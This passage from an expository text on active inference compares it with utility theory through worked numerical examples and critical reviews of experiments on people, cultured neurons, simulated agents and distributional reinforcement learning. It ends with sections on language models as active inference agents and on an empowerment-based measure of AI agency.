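Even a model that predicts every choice correctly can be wrong about why the person makes it. Suppose two managers each believe that silence leads to a quarrel with probability 0.1. Anna thinks speaking up would raise the chance to 0.5, and her preference gives peace 0.8 and a quarrel 0.2. Beth thinks it would raise the chance only to 0.3, but her preference gives peace 0.941 and a quarrel 0.059. The gap in log preference is ln 4 = 1.386 for Anna and ln 16 = 2.773 for Beth. If neither expects to learn anything, the advantage of silence is

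Anna: (0.5 − 0.1) × 1.386 = 0.555

Beth: (0.3 − 0.1) × 2.773 = 0.555.

With a precision of 1, both women keep quiet with probability 0.635, so an observer who sees only these choices can't tell whether a woman expects trouble or hates it. Other observations would distinguish the two women.

| Observation | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of silence in an ordinary conversation | 0.635 | 0.635 |
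| Her own estimate of the chance of a quarrel if she speaks up | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Probability of silence once she is convinced that this chance is 0.3 | 0.569 | 0.635 |
| Probability of choosing certain peace over a certain quarrel | 0.800 | 0.941 |

An experimenter can therefore ask people for their forecasts, change their beliefs with evidence, or offer them outcomes with known probabilities. Paying people for accurate forecasts makes their forecasts more trustworthy.

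A difference in precision can also offset a difference in preference. Carol shares Anna's forecasts, but her preference distribution gives peace a probability of only 2/3, and her precision is 2. Her gap in log preference is half of Anna's and her precision is double, so she gives the same answers as Anna in every row of the table. A choice between two options that differ only in information gain could distinguish them. If one option brings 0.693 more than the other, Anna takes it with probability 0.667 and Carol with probability 0.8. This test works only if active inference is right about how much weight people give to information.

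Utility theory has the same problem. In the earlier example, the ward manager put the chance of a quarrel at home at 0.5 and gave it a utility of −20, so speaking up was worth −5. A chance of 0.2 and a utility of −65 would give the same value, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−65) = −5. Savage's theory singles out one probability function only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Gershman notes that a theorist can always write utilities as log probabilities, and that whether people's beliefs and preferences coincide is an empirical question.

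Savage's assumption fails for the agents that active inference is supposed to describe well, whose preferences change with the context. Suppose a driver decides whether to cross a solid line to make way for a possible ambulance. Utility theory predicts the same choices if an observer halves the probability she gives to an emergency, doubles her stakes in one, and adjusts her stakes in normal traffic to match. Sounding a siren doesn't distinguish the two versions, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an emergency by the same factor in both. To learn her probability, the observer has to ask her for it or have her bet on an emergency with something worth the same to her in both contexts.

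## What experiments on people, neurons, simulated agents and language models show

Even an experimenter who knows what people believe can test active inference against utility theory only with a choice for which the two make different predictions. The theories differ over whether an agent values variety and information for their own sake, but a modeller can add a bonus for either one to a utility function. So if an active inference model predicts people's choices better than plain utility maximisation, that is weak evidence for active inference unless the researchers also fitted a utility model with such a bonus.

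Hodson, Mehta and Smith (2024), in their review *The empirical status of predictive coding and active inference*, found modest support for predictive coding, though models without feedback could explain some of the same results. Most studies of active inference had fitted a model to behaviour to describe differences between people, as the heartbeat study did. The models fitted reasonably well, but few researchers had formally compared them with rival models. *Prediction in action*, another review, responds to the complaint that the framework makes few distinct predictions that an experiment could refute.

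### Snack lotteries and the taste for variety

One early experiment compared the theories directly. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) asked 20 hungry students to choose between lotteries for snacks. Each lottery contained one to four snacks, all equally likely, drawn from the six that the student had ranked in the middle. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities. Each student made 300 choices, and at the end the researchers picked one choice at random and played out the lottery.

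A lottery over n equally likely snacks has an entropy of ln n, which is 0 for one snack and 1.386 for four. If the one-snack and four-snack lotteries have the same expected utility, a plain utility maximiser chooses between them at random. An active inference agent with a precision of 1 chooses the four-snack lottery with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. For the same reason, such an agent would rather flip a coin than place it.

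The students did tend to like variety. In a regression that also included expected utility and risk, higher entropy made 14 of them significantly more likely to choose a lottery and 3 significantly less likely. Schwartenbeck and colleagues also picked out trials in which active inference predicted a clear preference and utility maximisation predicted either none or the opposite one. In these trials, 75 per cent of choices matched the active inference prediction.

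The researchers then scored both models on how well they fitted the choices, with a penalty for each extra parameter. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Precision estimated for each person | Same precision for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | −4,680 | −5,171 |
| Expected utility | −4,957 | −5,167 |

Active inference fits better by 276 points in the first column, but one student accounts for 182 of them. It fitted 15 students better than utility maximisation did, and 5 worse. Those 5 showed the least taste for variety in the regression. The evidence therefore favours a taste for variety in most people, but not in everyone. When each model had to use a single precision for all students, the two fitted about equally well.

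Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the taste for variety as keeping one's options open. But chance decided which snack came out of the lottery, so a larger lottery left no more options open than a smaller one. Some students may have liked seeing more items on the screen. In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of colours, with nothing to win, and again tended to pick the larger set. This rules out hunger as the explanation, but not a liking for larger sets.

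The researchers accept that a utility model with a novelty bonus could account for their findings. They argue that active inference requires the taste for variety, whereas a utility theorist has to add it. However, the model they fitted scores a lottery by risk alone, as does Kuhn's utility maximiser with limited deliberation, so the experiment supports both theories equally.

The standard formula also includes ambiguity, so its prediction depends on what the modeller treats as the hidden state. If the hidden state is the snack that will come out, ambiguity is zero and the agent prefers variety. If it is the lottery itself, the four-snack lottery has 1.386 less risk than a single snack but 1.386 more ambiguity, so the agent is indifferent.

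### Paying for information

In another experiment, people had something to learn. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 25 people playing a game about collecting apples. In each of 120 rounds, a player chose between a safe path that always yielded 6 apples and a risky path that yielded between 0 and 12. The risky path had a good and a bad context, which switched at random. In some rounds, the player could give up one apple to ask a ranger which context it was.

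Players usually asked which context they were in. In the good context, they almost always took the risky path. In the bad context, they tried the risky path at first and then mostly chose the safe one. When they didn't know the context, they chose the two paths about equally often. An active inference model fitted these choices better than two reinforcement learning models, one that learned only the value of each action and one that also learned how the game worked.

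Neither rival model included a bonus for information. The active inference model had separate adjustable weights for information about the context, information about the odds, and reward, so it also differed from the standard theory, in which all three weights are 1. It had five adjustable parameters, while its rivals had two and three, though the scoring method penalised extra parameters.

The game itself also gives a utility maximiser a reason to ask. The risky path yields 9.6 apples on average in the good context and 2.4 in the bad one, so without the ranger's help both paths are worth 6. A player who asks can take the risky path only in the good context, which is worth

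0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 6.8.

Anyone who knows the odds therefore gains 0.8 apples a round by asking. A utility maximiser with many rounds left also has good reason to try the risky path early. The experiment is good evidence that people seek useful information, but both theories predict that.

The brain recordings add less evidence than the players' choices. When players chose a path, expected free energy and expected reward both correlated with activity in part of the middle frontal gyrus, a region towards the front of the brain. Since expected free energy includes expected reward, its correlation with activity doesn't establish that the brain computes expected free energy. A peer reviewer objected that the researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. Zhang and colleagues then made the correction, which changed some of the regions identified, and they called these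 results "somewhat unstable". The editors of *eLife* judged the final version of *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* valuable and its evidence solid.

Two experiments from outside the active inference literature test the value of information more sharply. In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore–exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014), people played two slot machines, one of which they knew less about. They chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six plays left than when they had one, as would a planner who values information for its later use. By contrast, *Intrinsic valuation of information in decision making under uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) found that people would give up money to learn the result of a lottery early, although they couldn't change it. Active inference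 predicts this, but a dislike of suspense would also explain it.

### When uncertainty puts people off

People sometimes avoid options they know little about. *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* reports an experiment in which people chose among six options whose odds changed over time. The study measured how unsure each person should be about the odds, an uncertainty that further tries would reduce. People explored less as this uncertainty rose. The study concludes that this falsifies the hypothesis that such uncertainty ought to make people explore, and links the result to the aversion to unknown odds that economists have long observed.

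This is a problem for the novelty term in expected free energy. Suppose an agent has counted one win and one loss on one machine, and ten of each on another. It expects to win half the time on both. On average, one more play would give it 0.193 of information about the odds on the first machine and 0.024 on the second, so an active inference agent prefers the machine it knows less about. A modeller could reverse this preference by giving novelty a negative weight, but that weight doesn't follow from expected free energy. Utility theorists have to explain the aversion too, because the expected reward is the same on both machines.

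Other evidence concerns learning and has little to do with exploration. In the task used in *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem*, people made two decisions at once and had to work out which decision had produced which outcome. A model that did this by minimising surprise captured their choices. The four models it was compared with had no way to infer this, and three of them were the same model with the inference switched off. The comparison is evidence that people infer which decision produced which outcome, but it doesn't test surprise minimisation against other methods of inference.

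### Neurons that play Pong

Experiments on cultured neurons are a different kind of test because they involve no instructions or monetary rewards. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes human and mouse cortical neurons grown on a chip that could stimulate them and record their activity. Electrical pulses indicated the ball's position in a simplified game of Pong, and the activity of two groups of cells moved the paddle up or down.

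The researchers based the feedback on the free energy principle. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular burst of stimulation. When it missed, they received four seconds of stimulation at random places and times. If neurons act to make their input predictable, they should learn to avoid misses. The cultures had longer rallies after the first five minutes of play. They did not improve in the same way when they received silence in place of both signals, or when the game simply continued after a miss.

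The controls establish that feedback matters, but they don't establish that the cells have a generative model. Random stimulation might simply disrupt whatever pattern of activity led to the miss. Suppose a culture has two stable patterns, one that hits the ball 80 per cent of the time and one that hits it 20 per cent of the time. If each miss has a 50 per cent chance of knocking the culture into the other pattern, it leaves the good pattern after 10 per cent of balls and the bad one after 40 per cent. In the long run it spends 80 per cent of its time in the good pattern and hits

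0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

of the balls, compared with 0.5 if it spent equal time in each. It improves without predicting anything. Silence wouldn't disrupt the bad pattern, so this account also fits the control groups.

The two signals differed in strength, frequency and length as well as predictability. A sharper test would give the cells equally strong and long signals after hits and misses, and vary only how predictable they are. The free energy account would gain more support if a regular signal still led the cells to repeat what they had done, even when it was as disruptive as the irregular one.

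### Neurons that separate two sources

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tested perception alone. They stimulated cultures of rat neurons through 32 electrodes, using two hidden sources that switched on and off independently. Half the electrodes followed the first source with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4, and the other half did the reverse. When only the first source was on, about 12 of the first 16 electrodes and 4 of the other 16 were active. The cells could identify the source only by combining signals from many electrodes.

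Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and some to the other. The researchers described the culture with a simple network model whose activity and connections change to reduce a function, which they showed has the same form as variational free energy. They used activity from the early sessions to predict how the connections would change later, and the predictions matched the data. Drugs that made the cells more or less excitable disrupted the separation of the sources, as a change in the network's prior beliefs would.

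Predicting later changes from early data is a stronger test than fitting a model afterwards, but the result supports the particular network model more than the general principle. A network can also learn to separate sources if its neurons inhibit each other and strengthen their connections when they are active together. Isomura and colleagues would regard this as the same process under another description, because their method translates networks of this type into free energy minimisation. The data could favour one account only if the two accounts predicted different connections. The experiment also provides no evidence about expected free energy, since the cultures had no actions to choose.

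### Goals in a grid world

Simulations can show what a theory implies, but they can't establish how people or neurons work. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* found that agents without goal shaping (the use of intermediate goals) often rank failing plans above successful ones. It also compared how quickly agents learn under different kinds of preference. The agents had to get from one corner of a three-by-three grid to the opposite corner in four moves, and 6 of the 256 possible plans succeed. A hard preference puts nearly all its probability on one square, while a soft one spreads it according to distance from the goal. Ten agents of each kind trained for 200 episodes.

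| Preference | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with goal shaping | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, with goal shaping | Agents learned more slowly, and some still failed occasionally |
| Soft, without goal shaping | At least 60 per cent succeeded in most later episodes, after a sharp drop around episode 50 |
| Hard, without goal shaping | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

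Agents without goal shaping eventually found all six routes and learned more about the effects of their moves, so they might cope better if something blocked a route. All four kinds of agent used active inference, so the study doesn't show whether another theory would do better. It also weakens any explanation of an animal's behaviour that leaves the animal's preferences vague, because the same theory with the same goal predicts reliable success or repeated failure depending on how the modeller specifies the goal.

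### One food source or two

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compared active inference with the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent has no goal except to keep its future paths of states and actions as varied as possible. Such an agent avoids starvation only because a dead agent has no further paths. The paper placed both kinds of agent in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent lost one unit of energy per move, gained 15 when it found food, and died at zero. It could tell whether a source had food only by going there. The active inference agent had no preference among living states but strongly preferred not to run out of energy.

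The active inference agent settled beside one of the two food sources and lived a long time, while the occupancy agent moved back and forth between them. Lowering the active inference agent's precision made it roam more but shortened its life. At a precision of 0.8, the two agents acted with similar randomness and lived about equally long, but the occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps and the active inference agent only 3.8 times. The active inference agent did not travel as often as the occupancy agent at any precision the researchers tried.

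The ambiguity term helps to explain why the agent stayed. At a food source, its observation of that source is certain and its observation of the other is a coin flip, so ambiguity is 0.693. Anywhere else, both observations are coin flips and ambiguity is 1.386, so crossing the grid raises the score at every step. The researchers expect an active inference agent to explore more widely where many places offer something to learn, so the result doesn't establish that such agents generally explore little. The researchers also chose the environment, and one of them, Rubén Moreno-Bote, helped to develop the occupancy principle.

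Both agents acted more variably when they were well fed and more directly when they were hungry, although neither had separate preferences for the two conditions. Some context-dependent behaviour may therefore need only an internal state, such as energy, that changes what each action leads to, rather than separate preferences for each context. Experimenters could also test the difference in travel on animals by estimating an animal's precision from other choices, then counting how often it moves between two feeders when it has no need to.

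### Distributional active inference

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributional Active Inference* that active inference had not yet brought major practical gains to reinforcement learning. They combine active inference with distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole range of total rewards an action might bring, not only the average. They add a compressed internal representation that groups situations with similar futures.

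In a first test, the agent saw two coordinates, but only a weighted sum of them mattered. If both coordinates count equally, the 100 positions on a 10-by-10 grid give only 19 different sums. As the grid grew, the new agent kept succeeding while the two standard methods failed. Without such structure, the methods performed similarly.

The researchers then tested 19 control tasks with simulated robots, including soft-bodied ones, and ranked each method by its final performance. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best. The second method is the same algorithm without the active inference component, and the third is DSAC, a leading distributional method.

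| Tasks | Distributional active inference | Without the active inference component | DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots (7 tasks) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Standard robots (7 tasks) | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Standard robots, from camera images (5 tasks) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The new method ranked first in all three groups and took about 12 per cent more computing time than comparable methods. On soft robots, its lead over the second method was smaller than the typical variation between runs. The comparison with the second method is the most useful because it isolates what the researchers added.

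Akgül and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their agent has no explicit expected free energy or separate term for information. It pursues an ordinary reward, and any curiosity comes indirectly from its uncertainty about how much reward to expect. The results are good evidence that compressed representations help an agent learn and that active inference can inspire useful algorithms, but they don't support the claim that agents should value information for its own sake. The paper also cites the review by Hodson and colleagues for "substantial empirical support", but the review's own conclusion is weaker.

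### Language models as atypical active inference agents

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Training lowers its average surprisal, the mean of −ln p(token). Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) therefore argue in *Predictive Minds* that such models fit the active inference framework better than their reputation as passive predictors suggests. They have a generative model of text and of the world that produced it. Their outputs are also actions, because they influence what users do and what people later publish.

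Kulveit and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 lacked only a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects. A model usually received no information about the effects of its answers. Its text might enter the training data of a later model, but this feedback was slow and sparse. The researchers expected developers to close the loop soon, and thought that models might then become more self-aware and begin to reduce prediction error by changing the world.

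By 2026, developers had closed much of this loop. A model working as an agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, often for hours. It also searches the web, sends messages and sees the replies. Within a task, each observation depends on the model's previous action and influences the next one. What the model learns this way usually lasts only as long as the text it is working with or the notes it saves, because its parameters normally stay fixed while it works. It still mostly lacks an animal's ability to learn lastingly from everyday experience.

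Developers have also trained models on the results of their own actions, but mainly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success on a task. This need not produce the drive that Kulveit and colleagues predicted. An agent that only wanted its forecasts to come true would leave a program broken if it expected the program to fail, while an agent trained on success would try to repair it. As with people's unwelcome predictions, active inference can describe the agent trained on success only by keeping its preference for a working program separate from its forecast that the program will fail.

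One common method of training language models rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for moving away from the model it started as. The model that best meets this objective has the same form as the utility maximiser with limited deliberation, with the original model as its default and the reward as its utility. The original model's predictions also work like a habit in active inference, so both theories can describe the result. To tell the theories apart, a researcher could let a language-model agent pay for a fact irrelevant to its task, and vary whether its training had rewarded curiosity.

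Language models also handle context much like the agents described earlier. A model infers a different kind of conversation from a formal hospital message than from a family quarrel, and its predictions of what comes next change accordingly. This requires neither a change in its parameters nor a separate set of desires. It is less clear whether later training gives a model preferences that hold in all contexts or only in contexts like those it was trained in. The same question arises about people in shard theory.

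### Measuring agency in AI systems

Friston and colleagues proposed in 2026 to use active inference models to measure how much agency an AI system has. The idea comes from psychiatry, where researchers fit a model to a patient's behaviour and look for the parameters that explain the symptoms. The proposal has three criteria for agency, which are that an agent's actions come from its beliefs and desires, that they follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and that an observer can trace them to its internal states. An active inference model meets the third criterion easily, because it stores its beliefs and preferences as separate lists of probabilities.

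Their measure is empowerment, the most information, in bits, that an agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation. If n actions lead to entirely different observations, empowerment is log₂ n. The researchers calculated it for a simplified T-maze in which the left and right arms are traps.

| Where the agent is | Actions it can tell apart by their results | Empowerment | Label |
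|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, because both arms look equally uncertain | 1 bit | Intermediate agency |
| In an arm | 1, because nothing it does changes what it sees | 0 bits | Low agency |
| At the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits | High agency |

Visiting the cue raises empowerment because the agent can then predict what each arm holds. Friston and colleagues conclude that exploring increases an agent's control over its surroundings. They also argue that only physical limits work for governing a system with no agency, while governing a system with high agency calls for influencing its preferences.

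The three labels describe one agent in three places. An agent that goes to the cue and then to the cheese passes from intermediate to high to zero agency in two moves, and scores lowest just after getting what it wants. The simulation does not test whether limits or changes in preference would control the agent better. The measure also ignores what the agent wants, because it considers every action the agent could take. The researchers discuss a version that counts only the actions an agent would choose. Under that version, an agent that reliably goes to the cue and then to the cheese always has zero empowerment.

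The score also depends on how a researcher describes observations. In the standard software version of the maze, an observation combines position, reward and cue, which gives 24 combinations. Each action then leads to different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Friston and colleagues designed their smaller maze partly to avoid this, and suggest counting only the observations that an agent has preferences about. The problem would be worse for a language model that acts by typing commands, because almost every command produces different text. Nearly any model would score close to the maximum until someone decided which differences matter.
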